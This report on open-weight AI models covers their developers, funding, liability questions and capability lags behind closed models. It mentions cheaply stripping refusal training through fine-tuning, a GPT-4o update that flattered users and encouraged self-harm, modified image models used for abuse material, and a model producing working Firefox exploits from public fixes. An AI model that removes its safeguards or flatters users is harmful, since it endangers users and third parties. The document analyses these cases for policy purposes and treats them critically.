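# Who builds open-weight AI models, and who should bear the cost of the harm they do

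## What does publishing a model's weights mean, and why does it matter who builds the model?

An open-weight model is an AI model that anyone may download, run and change. The download is mainly the model's weights, the numbers (often billions of them) that determine how the model turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. The developer of a closed model keeps its weights private and lets customers send requests through a website or a programming interface (an API).

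Developers set a model's weights by training it. They feed the model enormous amounts of text, images or sound, and software repeatedly measures the error in the model's outputs and adjusts the weights to reduce it. The result is called a base model. Bengio and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, put the cost of leading models at hundreds of millions of dollars.

Fine-tuning is a shorter and far cheaper round of training that starts from finished weights. *Open-Access AI* (Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, 2024) gives the example of engineers who retrain a general language model on Stephen Sondheim's lyrics so that it writes in his style. The engineers supply the lyrics and some computing time, since the model they downloaded can already write English. Fine-tuning can also remove safeguards. Developers usually train a model to refuse certain requests, and Nobel and colleagues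 estimate that a determined person can undo that training for less than $200.

Hosting a model can mean storing its weights for others to download, or running it on the host's own machines and selling access to it. Selling access matters because many people could not run a large model themselves. Some open-weight models need specialised hardware, but Hedlin (2026) points out in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that others fit on a personal device.

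### Open weights and open source

People often call any downloadable model "open source", usually incorrectly. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, defines open-source AI as a system released with its weights, the complete code for training and running it, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. The terms must also let anyone use, study, modify and share the system for any purpose.

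Most releases supply only the weights. Inkling, which the American company Thinking Machines Lab released in July 2026, is a typical example. Willison (2026), in *Inkling*, reports that the model has 975 billion parameters and a permissive licence, that it was trained on 45 trillion tokens (small fragments of text, images, audio and video), and that the document on its training data contains almost nothing of interest. Other developers attach conditions to the weights themselves. Meta's licence for Llama 3.2, for example, excluded companies with more than 700 million monthly users.

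Without the data and code, an outsider can adjust a model but cannot rebuild it. *Project Greenhouse* (2026), a paper on fully open search systems, lists changes that cannot be made with weights alone: a different training data mixture, training objective or architecture. Nobel and colleagues compare the problem to working out a cake's recipe from the finished cake. An organisation that depends on fine-tuning other people's models therefore has no source of new ones if the releases stop. It has a large stake in the rules for developers but is not a developer itself, and the two roles are confused in much of the political argument.

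### From the developer to the injured third party

Partnership on AI's *Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* (2024) divides the work on an open model among those who train it, those who fine-tune it, those who host it and those who build it into products. Thinking Machines trained its model Inkling and, in the final phase, used data generated by other open models, including one from the Chinese laboratory Moonshot AI, according to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026). The company then put the full weights on Hugging Face, a library of downloadable models, and offered fine-tuning through its own service.

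The rest of this example is invented, but ordinary. A hobbyist fine-tunes the downloaded weights to write more persuasively and posts the result. The new version no longer refuses some requests that the original refused, though the hobbyist didn't intend this. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) note in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken safeguards. A small company builds the hobbyist's version into a service for writing sales emails. One of its customers uses the service to write messages posing as a bank, and a pensioner who receives one loses her savings. She never used the model or agreed to anyone's terms of use, and she probably couldn't name any of the parties involved.

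What each party can see, change or stop depends heavily on whether the weights are public:

| Party | With a closed model | With an open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Sees requests to its service; can filter them, patch the model, close an account or withdraw the model | Sees nothing of copies running elsewhere; can publish a fix but not install it; cannot recall copies |
| Host | Usually the developer, or a cloud company under contract to it | A download site can delete its own copy; a company that runs the model can monitor and cut off its own customers |
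| Modifier | Fine-tunes through the developer's service, if the developer offers one, and under its rules | Can change any weight, strip safeguards and publish the result, which is then beyond recall too |
| Deployer | Chooses the data, tools and human checks around the model; loses the model if the developer withdraws it | Makes the same choices; also picks the version and can keep running it |
| User | Chooses the task; the developer or deployer can cut off access | Chooses the task; with a private copy, answers to no provider |
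| Injured third party | Can stop nothing; the developer's records may help to trace the cause | Can stop nothing; there may be no records at all |

The two columns differ most in whether the developer can withdraw a model after release. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the earlier version. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with the same company's open-weight gpt-oss-120b, which had more than three million downloads a month and which OpenAI had no way to take back. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence before any foreign person could use two of its closed models. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight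 Models* (Khawam, 2026) reports that Anthropic disabled both models for all customers worldwide because it could not check every user's nationality in real time. Anthropic could not have cut off access this way if the weights had been public.

Sites that host models can prevent some misuse. *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (2023) identified Hugging Face as a possible chokepoint for policy. Bengio and colleagues observe that deleting a model there deters casual misusers, but a motivated person can find a copy stored or posted elsewhere. Tse and colleagues add that restrictions on a model's use often disappear when someone uploads a modified version.

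Closed developers also have limited control over how their models are used. Tse and colleagues, who include staff of the Chinese open-weight developer Z.AI, point out that customers have used closed developers' fine-tuning services to override safeguards, and that a closed developer sees little of what its customers do with the output. An open-weight developer has full control of its model until release, when it selects the training data, tests the model and decides whether to publish. Filtering hazardous material out of the training data is one of the strongest defences, because fine-tuning cannot restore knowledge that a model never acquired, though a user can still supply the missing information later.

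In *Responsibility follows control*, Buytaert (2026), the founder of the open-source Drupal project, argues from this division of labour that each party should answer for the choices it controls. The developer would answer for testing and release, the deployer for what data and tools the system can reach and which actions need human approval, and the user for deliberate misuse. The rule is sensible, but it doesn't settle how to divide responsibility when several parties each controlled something, as the hobbyist, the email company, the fraudster and, at one time, Thinking Machines did. Bengio and colleagues say it is unclear who should be accountable when someone modifies an open-weight model for harmful purposes.

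### Costs and benefits that fall on outsiders

The pensioner's loss is an externality, which is a cost or benefit that falls on people outside the transaction that causes it. Worse cases have actually occurred. According to Casper and colleagues, modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material, and the victims had no part in downloading the models. Externalities can also be good. When the Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of its R1 model, outside researchers could run independent safety studies on a model close to the best available at the time. People who never dealt with DeepSeek stand to gain from those studies, and DeepSeek cannot charge them for that benefit.

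A developer who neither pays for the harm a model does nor profits from the good it does may release a model that is too dangerous, or withhold one that would have done mostly good. Hardly anyone in the dispute denies that open weights can do both harm and good. Anthropic, which sells closed models, calls open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* also calls safe open models a public good, and grants that misuse is a real risk and that release is irreversible. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a letter defending open weights that more than 250 organisations signed, concedes that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse.

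The law can address harm before or after it happens. Liability applies afterwards, when a court orders someone to compensate the victim. A duty requires testing, documentation or restraint in advance, and breaching it is an offence whether or not anyone gets hurt. Buytaert offers bars as a comparison. An American bar needs a licence to serve alcohol, and in many states it can also be liable if it serves a visibly drunk customer who then injures someone. SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that never became law, brought both approaches into the debate over AI. It would have required creators of very large models to test them and certify that they were unlikely to cause major harm, and critics objected above all to the added liability, as Understanding AI's *A California bill could seriously limit open-weight AI models* reported at the time.

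A testing duty costs a small developer money on every release it covers, while liability costs little until something goes wrong, when the damages may exceed everything the developer owns.

### Two claims that evidence can test

The sides in this dispute have changed little since SB 1047. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) describes the two leading American closed laboratories warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models, while startups, researchers and advocates of openness oppose them. Critics of the laboratories, including the Trump adviser David Sacks, suspect regulatory capture, meaning rules that serve the firms they are supposed to restrain. The suspicion is reasonable, since closed laboratories would gain from burdens on open rivals. But Amazon, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed the letter defending open weights, so both sides have financial interests,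 and their motives cannot settle the two factual claims in dispute.

**The first claim is that duties on developers would fall mainly on small independent developers.** Slater (2026), in *Supporting Openness & Safety*, describes a similar problem with a California law that required providers of operating systems to collect each user's age at account setup. Apple or Microsoft could comply, but volunteers maintain many versions of the free Linux system, and some of those versions have no central user accounts. After protests, legislators rewrote the law to exclude such projects. The episode shows that a rule written with a large central company in mind can burden volunteers, but it isn't evidence of how many volunteers train powerful AI models.

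The claim also has an indirect form, in which a large company responds to the duties by no longer publishing weights, and the small firms that build on its models suffer. Bloomberg Law's *AI Startups Push to Limit or Kill California Public Safety Bill* reports that opponents of SB 1047 feared Meta would do this. Microsoft likewise praises open-weight models because startups and universities can build on them "without training one from scratch". The indirect claim may well be right, but it is a different complaint because it treats small firms as customers of developers. An exemption for small developers would not help a startup whose supplier has stopped publishing weights.

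**The second claim is that models capable of serious harm come from organisations able to bear the duties.** Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 1047, defended it by saying it would apply to only a few firms. Anthropic now supports mandatory safety testing for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, and welcomes proposals that exempt less capable ones, such as those from startups and universities. A 2024 article in Tech Policy Press gave the standard reply that the computing power and money used to build large models grow severalfold each year, so a threshold that covers only the largest models today will soon cover harmless ones too.

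Both claims could be true. A badly designed law might burden a graduate student whose model hurts nobody, even if every dangerous model comes from a rich company. The solution would then be a better threshold for when the law applies. The first claim fails if few small independent developers train models the rules would cover. The second fails if a small group can train a dangerous model, or if someone can cheaply modify a harmless model to make it dangerous. It also fails in practice if the developer has the money but is outside every court's reach.

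### Who counts as a small independent developer?

In this report, a small independent developer is one that trains its own base model and has no large corporate parent, state budget or venture funding in the hundreds of millions of dollars. The definition is based on funding because the dispute is about who can afford the duties. "Startup" is too broad a term, since it covers both a two-person company and a young laboratory with billions from investors.

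Base models and derivatives should be counted separately. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre et al., 2025) uses a workable test: a model is a derivative if it inherits another model's weights and somebody then trains them further, compresses them or merges them with others. Sharing an architecture or code is not enough. Inkling therefore counts as a base model even though it was trained partly on another model's outputs, and the hobbyist's version counts as a derivative.

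The distinction greatly changes the count of developers. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) covers 1.86 million models on Hugging Face and links fine-tuned models to their parents in large family trees. Counting each upload as the work of a separate developer would give Thinking Machines and the hobbyist equal weight and suggest that amateurs dominate the field. Leaving out modifiers would be just as misleading, because the model that reached the pensioner was the hobbyist's.

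## Who trains the strongest open-weight models?

Large technology companies and heavily funded young laboratories train the strongest open-weight models, and the leading ones are Chinese. Universities, public institutes and non-profits also train models from scratch, but theirs are much weaker. Volunteers once published some of the largest open language models, but they no longer have one that comes near the most capable models.

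The table lists twelve models whose weights anyone can download. Sizes are total counts of parameters, another word for weights. MIT and Apache 2.0 are standard software licences that allow almost any use, including commercial use. Developers replace their models every few months, and newer versions of several of these already exist.

| Model | Developer and country | Weights published | Size and licence | Where the money comes from |
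|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot AI, China | November 2026 | 2.8 trillion; Moonshot's own licence | Venture capital, Chinese technology firms, state-owned China Mobile |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI, China | July 2026 | 2.8 trillion; Moonshot's own licence | As above |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | DeepSeek, China | April 2026 (preview) | 1.6 trillion; MIT | The hedge fund High-Flyer; outside investors since June 2026 |
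| GLM-5 | Z.ai, China | February 2026 | 744 billion; MIT | Stock market listing, earlier venture capital |
| Mistral Large 4 | Mistral, France | October 2026 | About 1 trillion | Venture capital, the chip-equipment maker ASML |
| Inkling | Thinking Machines Lab, US | July 2026 | 975 billion; permissive licence | Venture capital |
| gpt-oss-120b | OpenAI, US | August 2025 | 117 billion; Apache 2.0 | Investors including Microsoft, sales of closed models |
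| Qwen3.5 | Alibaba, China | February 2026 | 397 billion; Apache 2.0 | Online shopping and cloud services |
| Nemotron 3 Super | Nvidia, US | March 2026 | 120 billion; Nvidia's own licence | Chip sales |
| Gemma 4 | Google, US | April 2026 | 31 billion; Apache 2.0 | Advertising and cloud services |
| Olmo 3 | Ai2, US | November 2025 | 32 billion; Apache 2.0 | Philanthropy, with grants from the US government and Nvidia |
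| Apertus | EPFL, ETH Zurich and the Swiss supercomputing centre | September 2025 | 70 billion; Apache 2.0 | Swiss public funds |

The largest models are mixtures of experts, which contain many sub-networks and use only a few at a time. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reports that the model uses about 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion parameters at once. DeepSeek-V4-Pro uses 49 billion, according to SemiAnalysis' *Inference Dashboard / Model*. Whoever runs such a model still has to hold all of it in memory, and Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, gives the size of the K3 download as 1.56 terabytes, which is too large for almost anyone to run at home.

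### The developers and their backers

Alibaba, Google and Nvidia fund their open-weight models with money from their other businesses. Amazon joined them on 1 December 2026 by releasing a downloadable model called Ergo, The Rundown AI reported that month. These companies can release models in large numbers, as Alibaba did in 2024 with more than 100 open-weight models from one generation of its Qwen family (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026, *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*).

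The laboratories funded by investors are younger, and several are startups in name only. Yang Zhilin founded Moonshot in 2023. China Money Network's *Moonshot AI Firm Files for Hong Kong IPO, Eyes $3 Billion Raise* (2026) reports that its investors include Alibaba and Tencent, and that it raised over $2 billion in May 2026 from backers including the delivery company Meituan and China Mobile. Two months later, Moonshot raised another $3.5 billion at a valuation of $35 billion, according to *China’s Moonshot AI passes funding goal to hit $45.2 billion valuation* (2026), whose headline gives the valuation in Singapore dollars. It had sought between $1 billion and $2 billion. Z.ai, which is already publicly traded, had a market value of $66 billion in September.

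DeepSeek took no outside investment until 2026. Before then, High-Flyer, a hedge fund with the same founder, Liang Wenfeng, funded the company, according to Dina's *DeepSeek closes $7bn-plus round with an unusual structure* (2026). In June DeepSeek raised about 50 billion yuan ($7 billion), including 20 billion from Liang himself. A much larger round followed in the autumn. Company registration records imply that DeepSeek was then worth about $91.7 billion, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* (2026).

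Public institutes and non-profits have far fewer resources. Two Swiss federal universities trained Apertus with the national supercomputing centre. Ai2, a research institute in Seattle that Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen set up, trains the Olmo models. Both groups publish their training data and code along with the weights, so their models come much closer to meeting the Open Source Initiative's definition of open source than Moonshot's or DeepSeek's do.

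### Who is near the frontier?

Moonshot AI, DeepSeek and Z.ai all train near-frontier open-weight models, which match what the best models could do up to about a year earlier. Moonshot's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* reports that the model scored 65.7% on a test of coding agents, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and just behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Developers choose which scores to advertise, and both rivals have since released stronger models, but a model that comes this close on a demanding test is near the frontier. *What comes next with open models*, an essay in the newsletter Interconnects, estimates that the best open-weight models have always been six to eighteen months behind the best closed ones.

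Large technology companies are harder to rank because most of them don't release their best models. OpenAI and Google publish weights only for models much smaller than the ones they sell. Alibaba's largest open Qwen models are closer in size to the ones it sells, but it has also kept some of its biggest models closed. Interconnects recommends gpt-oss-120b and Nemotron 3 Super to people who run models on their own machines, but for their good balance of performance and price rather than for matching the frontier.

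Neither Ai2 nor the Swiss institutes have a near-frontier model. According to the same essay, Olmo is a major step down in quality from Alibaba's small Qwen models, which are well short of the frontier.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google train the strongest models and keep those weights private. Anthropic has never published the weights of a Claude model. Amazon and Google have both invested heavily in Anthropic while also publishing open-weight models of their own. Interconnects points out that open laboratories have far smaller budgets than closed ones. Moonshot is small compared with OpenAI but enormous compared with a university group, which helps explain why the two sides of the dispute can describe the same developers so differently.

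### When volunteers trained the largest open models

In 2020 volunteers on the chat service Discord founded EleutherAI to build an open equivalent of GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI had just made available through an API. They published GPT-J, with 6 billion parameters, in 2021 and GPT-NeoX-20B, with 20 billion, in February 2022. GPT-NeoX-20B was among the largest language models that anyone could download at the time, but Kimi K3 has 140 times as many parameters.

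The volunteers didn't pay for the computing. Google lent the chips for GPT-J, and the cloud company CoreWeave supplied them for GPT-NeoX-20B. More than a thousand researchers, mostly unpaid, contributed to BLOOM, a 176-billion-parameter model from 2022, which they trained on a supercomputer owned by the French state. EleutherAI became a non-profit institute in 2023 and now focuses more on studying models than on training large ones.

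The picture of the hobbyist developer probably comes from this history. It was accurate for about two years, and even then volunteer projects needed a company or a government to lend them computers.

### Why give away something so expensive?

Interconnects argues that very few businesses have a real financial reason to build open models, and that hope, principle or generosity drives most of the work. That may give the companies too much credit, since several have ways to make money from a free model, although it is far from clear that the money covers the cost.

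One way to make money from an open-weight model is to sell access to it on the developer's own machines. Moonshot offered K3.1 Pro through its apps and API before publishing the weights. Moonshot and Z.ai both sell coding subscriptions, and Interconnects reports high demand for them even though the models are free to download, because most people would rather pay for a cheap service than work out how to run the model. But any cloud company can download the same weights and undercut the developer.

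Moonshot has used its licences to keep some leverage over the large companies that profit from its work. Its licence for an earlier model, K2, required any product with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue to display the model's name. K3 and K3.1 Pro each have their own licence, and China Money Network reports that Moonshot has been negotiating with Microsoft, Amazon and Google for a share of the revenue from hosting Kimi. Under a plain MIT licence, those companies would owe nothing. NVIDIA's *DeepSeek-V4-Pro* (2026) confirms that DeepSeek uses that licence for V4-Pro, so DeepSeek has given up this leverage.

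Chip makers have the most straightforward motive. Anyone who runs an open-weight model needs hardware, and Nvidia sells it. Interconnects calls this the one great reason to be open and finds no other company with as good a reason. Nvidia benefits no matter who trained the model, which is presumably why it offers DeepSeek-V4-Pro on its own trial service. Similarly, in China, Huawei announced software support for running K3.1 Pro on its Ascend chips when the model's weights came out.

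A company may also publish weights to weaken a rival. A firm that makes its money from one product gains when the things people use alongside it become cheap. The investor Bill Gurley argued in 2011 that Google paid for Android largely to protect its search business, and commentators often explain Meta's Llama models in the same way. Interconnects doubts that many firms will keep this up now that competing well costs billions of dollars. The debut of Moonshot's K3 set off a fall in technology shares, which shows that open releases can hurt competitors but is weak evidence of what Moonshot intended.

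Reputation is a motive for almost every developer. A single good model can win users and attention without a sales force, and investors notice. Moonshot's July fundraising may be an example, although investors may have been paying for a very capable model, open or not. The company had shown K3 earlier that month, before publishing the weights on 27 July, and news that the round had closed came two days after the release.

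The evidence on recruiting is thinner still. Engineers may well prefer a laboratory that publishes its work, and DeepSeek built a reputation for doing so. Yet Read, in *DeepSeek Completes First Funding Round, Raises Over CNY 50 Billion*, names competition for top AI talent as one of the pressures that made it hard for DeepSeek to keep funding itself, so openness evidently didn't make good researchers cheap to hire.

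These motives affect how a developer would respond to a new legal duty. Nvidia could treat the cost of safety testing as part of the cost of selling chips. Moonshot could recover some of it from subscriptions. Ai2 earns nothing from its releases to offset the cost, so an expensive duty would be more likely to stop it from publishing. A law that applied only to near-frontier models would not cover Ai2, at least for now.

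### What states pay for

Several governments openly fund open-weight models. Swiss public money paid for Apertus. In the United States, the National Science Foundation supports Ai2, and Jin and colleagues mention the Department of Energy's Genesis Open Models initiative, which treats open-weight models as infrastructure for science. None of this spending has yet produced a near-frontier model.

China is the more important case, and the one where people most often confuse what is documented with what they suspect. Official support for openness is documented. Jin and colleagues trace it from a 2015 strategy called Internet Plus, through the 14th Five-Year Plan, which encouraged open-source communities and the sharing of data and designs, to a 2025 document that called for "a thriving open-source ecosystem". In 2026 President Xi Jinping called for open-source development at the opening of the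 World Artificial Intelligence Conference.

The state also put money into DeepSeek when the company first took outside investment, in June 2026. The National AI Industry Investment Fund contributed 1 billion yuan, about 2% of the total. Read reports that the fund got much better terms than its stake would suggest. Other outside investors had to buy into a partnership that Liang manages, with no votes and a five-year ban on selling. The state fund invested in DeepSeek directly, kept its voting rights and can sell at any time.

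Two state-owned telephone companies, China Mobile and China Telecom, also invested in the autumn round, according to registration records seen by Yicai Global, which put China Mobile's share of the round at about 7.7%. That is roughly $1.2 billion if the reported total of 105.5 billion yuan is right. The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding* counts some of China's most powerful state-backed institutions among the investors.

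It is a much bigger step to conclude that the Chinese state causes these companies to publish their weights. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025 and a preview of V4 on 24 April 2026, according to its release list (DeepSeek, 2026). The company had no outside shareholders on either date, so state investment cannot explain those releases, although a government can influence a company without owning any of it.

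American export controls are another possible explanation. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted the sale of advanced chips to China. A laboratory without enough chips to serve every customer can reach more people by letting others run its model. Moonshot fits this explanation, since demand for K3 strained its computing capacity. To look for a wider pattern, Jin and colleagues counted how often developers copied language-model projects on GitHub, a code-sharing site, to work on them. Around major American policy events, weekly copies per project rose by 0.143 for projects associated with China and by 0.012 for those associated with the United States.

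The gap is large in relative terms, and it was widest around the chip restrictions. But it measures what programmers did with open projects, whereas a few executives decide whether to publish a model's weights. The study reports an association but doesn't prove a cause. It also notes that both governments were promoting open-source AI before the controls tightened.

The evidence suggests that the Chinese state encourages open weights and now owns part of at least two leading developers, through China Mobile in Moonshot's case. Nobody has shown that it orders the releases. The fund's voting rights in DeepSeek could matter later if the government wanted to keep a dangerous model private, or to release one that the company would rather withhold.

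### Can the developers of dangerous models afford the duties?

For general-purpose language models, the table supports the claim that dangerous models come from organisations able to bear the duties. Every developer with a near-frontier model either has billions of dollars from investors or belongs to a giant company. If a thorough programme of safety tests cost $10 million, that would be about 0.3% of what Moonshot raised in July alone.

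Even the language-model developers that come closest to being exceptions had a lot of money. DeepSeek had no outside investors when it published R1, but a hedge fund financed it. Thinking Machines was barely a year old when it trained Inkling, but it had already raised about $2 billion.

Interconnects describes Moondream as a startup that builds small models for understanding images on a tiny budget, and says they compete with Qwen and Llama on practical tasks. So a small team can match big companies if the task is narrow enough. Reading images is a fairly harmless speciality, but other narrow specialities may not be.

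Image generation is the best counterexample, because the harm there has already happened. Stable Diffusion, which did more than any other model to make open-weight image generation popular, came out in August 2022. A university group in Munich developed it with two young companies, Runway and Stability AI, and Stability did not announce its first large funding round, of about $100 million, until two months after the release. People mainly use modified models of this kind to make the synthetic abuse images that Casper and colleagues describe. A rule that covered only frontier language models from rich companies would not have applied to Stable Diffusion.

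People who modify models complicate the claim in another way. Jin and colleagues compared developers' official releases with versions that other people had fine-tuned from them. In every size class, the best modified versions repeatedly matched or beat the originals on standard tests. The advantage shrank as the models grew, which suggests that outsiders have the least to add to the most capable ones. But how much they can add also depends on their resources. Moonshot's K3.1 Pro counts as a derivative because it inherits K3's weights, and Moonshot improved it by using much more computing power in the later stages of training. Another well-funded company could do the same with somebody else's model.

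A high valuation also doesn't mean a company can pay damages. DeepSeek's valuation of $91.7 billion is an estimate of future profits. The registered capital of its operating company, the amount its shareholders have formally committed, was 19.9 million yuan, or about $3 million. The company has far more cash than that after two funding rounds, but anyone who sues it generally can't collect from its investors. Dina (2026), in *Moonshot chases $50bn valuation with a double raise*, notes that investors are investing heavily in Moonshot even as open-weight AI loses money. If one of these companies failed, its weights would still be in circulation, and a person harmed by them years later might have no developer left to sue. A duty to test before release avoids that problem, because the developer has to pay for the tests while it still has the money.

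## How capable and how dangerous are these models?

On most tests, the best open-weight models do about as well as the best closed models did three to ten months earlier. They can now build working attacks on widely used software. Documented harm is much rarer than the test results might suggest, except for the synthetic child abuse images that people make with modified image models.

### How to measure a lag

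A lag is the time between the day a closed model first reaches a score and the day an open-weight model matches it. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives an example. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026. It scored 337 on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, a scale for comparing models over time, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 64 days earlier. The lag grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model comes out, so by 3 December it was 93 days. That day, Amazon's Ergo, the leading American open-weight model, was 177 days behind.

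No single test can distinguish between strong models for long, because they eventually get nearly everything right and their scores become too similar. The research organisation Epoch AI therefore combines results from many tests, or benchmarks, into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The points have no natural unit, but for comparison, OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150, and GPT-5.5, from April 2026, scores about 158.

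In October 2025 Epoch AI measured how long open-weight models had taken to catch up with closed models at each level on the index. The average lag was 3.5 months, which Epoch reported as "around 3", with a 90% confidence interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months. Individual lags varied widely. DeepSeek-V2 took about 14 months to catch up with GPT-4, while Meta's Llama 3.1-405B was level with the best closed model when it came out in July 2024.

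In May 2026 Epoch AI instead averaged the lag over days. For each day since the start of the year, it took the best open-weight model available and found the last date on which the best closed model was not clearly better. The average lag was four months, or 8 points on the index.

The estimated lag depends a lot on when two models count as level. Because the scores are uncertain, Epoch recalculated them many times from randomly resampled test results, and treated an open-weight model as level with a closed one if it scored higher in at least 5% of the recalculations. If the open-weight model needed the higher score outright, the average lag would be six months. For example, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, scored 151.6, but Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 five months earlier. Kimi was therefore at least five months behind under the stricter rule, though Epoch's rule might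 treat a two-point difference as a tie.

Epoch describes the gap as slightly larger in 2026 than in 2025, but the increase from three months to four is poor evidence that open-weight models were falling behind. It is well within the earlier estimate's margin of error, and the method changed between the two estimates.

### Why the estimates disagree

The choice of tests matters even more than the choice of rule. Researchers compared open-weight and closed models on 17 benchmarks in 2026 and found that the open-weight models lagged by four to six months on the nine public benchmarks and by eight to ten months on the eight private ones. They set score thresholds on each benchmark, usually 5 percentage points apart, and measured the time from when the first closed model crossed each threshold to when the first open-weight model did.

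Anyone can read the questions in a public benchmark, so a developer can train on them or on close imitations, sometimes by accident. The questions in a private benchmark are mostly secret. If open-weight developers tune their models harder for the public tests, as Epoch also suspects, their public scores will overstate their models' ability. An innocent explanation for part of the difference is that people who run private tests on Chinese models often use outside hosts to keep the questions secret, and a badly configured host can make a model perform worse than it should.

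The private figure probably better indicates how the models handle unfamiliar work. Epoch's researchers gave six leading models 11 tasks from their own jobs, such as data analysis and research design. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the closed models did best on well-defined tasks and that the open-weight models struggled even with those. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that open-weight models were about seven months behind on a test of reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly.

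In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) conclude instead that the time open-weight models take to match closed ones halves with each era of language models. They divide the history of these models into three eras, each with its own benchmarks, and measure how long open-weight models took to match the closed model that began the era. Open-weight models took eight and a half months to match OpenAI's o1-preview, which began the era of reasoning models in September 2024. In the current era of agents, models that carry out long tasks on a computer, they took 4.8 months to match Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and six months to match OpenAI's GPT-5.2.

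The 17-benchmark study found instead that the gap has widened since DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. Both results can be right, because the time open models take to match the first model of an era is a poor measure of the lead that later closed models have built up by then. But three eras are very few data points for concluding that this time halves with each era, and a drop from eight and a half months to six is less than a halving. Cloutier and colleagues also admit that they still prefer Claude Fable 5 for daily work, even though Kimi K3 beats it on their own benchmarks.

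All these estimates use release dates, but a closed laboratory may have a model long before selling it. GPT-4 finished training 218 days before its release, according to Cloutier and colleagues. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which was exceptionally good at hacking, and gave it only to selected organisations that defend software. Epoch's index also leaves out models without enough public test results, which can include a laboratory's best. The gap between the models closed laboratories have and those anyone can download is therefore larger than the published lags. Open-weight developers also hold back finished models, but usually for less time. Moonshot, for instance, sold access to K3.1 Pro in October and published the weights in November.

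### Can they hack?

The lag matters most in cybersecurity, where it is the time defenders have to use the best closed models before attackers can download something similar. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, first published an estimate in July 2026. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

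AISI uses two kinds of test. The first is a set of 70 short tasks, ranging from beginner to expert level, such as finding a flaw in a program. The second is the cyber range, a simulated network that the model has to break into step by step without human help. One range imitates a company network of about 20 machines. The attack takes 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours.

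Epoch's own estimate comes from a version of its index that covers only cybersecurity tests. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* ranks Z.ai's GLM-5.3 first among open-weight models as of October 2026. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports later tests of Kimi K3.1 Pro on three new ranges with stronger defences.

| Open-weight model | Test | Closed models at a similar level | Lag |
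|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | AISI, short tasks | Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | AISI, short tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI, company network | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| GLM-5.3 | Barry, cybersecurity index | Between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 | 6 to 7 months |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | AISI, three newer ranges | Claude Mythos 5 | About 5 months |

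The agreement is impressive for such different tests, but each has weaknesses. The company network had no human defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so a model that does well there might fail against a well-guarded company. Mantell and Stewart warn that some scores on Epoch's cybersecurity index come from only a few tests. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) independently reached a similar view of GLM-5.2, judging it probably the best open-weight model for hacking at its release but significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

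A single benchmark can give a very different impression from a broader index. Z.ai's GLM-5.3, announced in August, scored 84.5% on a test of finding known security flaws, ahead of both Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). On Epoch's index, which covers more than security, the model scored 160 in October, against 171 for the best closed models. Z.ai delayed publishing the weights by two weeks while it tested and strengthened the model's safeguards, but anyone who downloads a model can remove its safeguards.

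Open-weight models can become more dangerous even if their lag stays constant. An open-weight model that was six months behind in 2024 was bad at hacking, because every model was. In the spring of 2026, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had measured, and by November anyone could download a model with comparable skills.

Such models are also cheap. AISI estimated that a full attempt at one of its ranges cost about $85 with Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, although the Chinese models didn't always get as far.

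The most worrying result comes from an experiment on real software. Mozilla's fixes for security flaws in its Firefox browser appear in public code before users receive the update. An attacker who can work out the flaw from the fix has a short time to exploit it. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, gave GLM-5.3 only the information that was public when each version came out. The model produced working attacks on all six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October, each within two days and for about $1,000 of computing. A victim only had to visit a web page for the attacker to read files on their computer.

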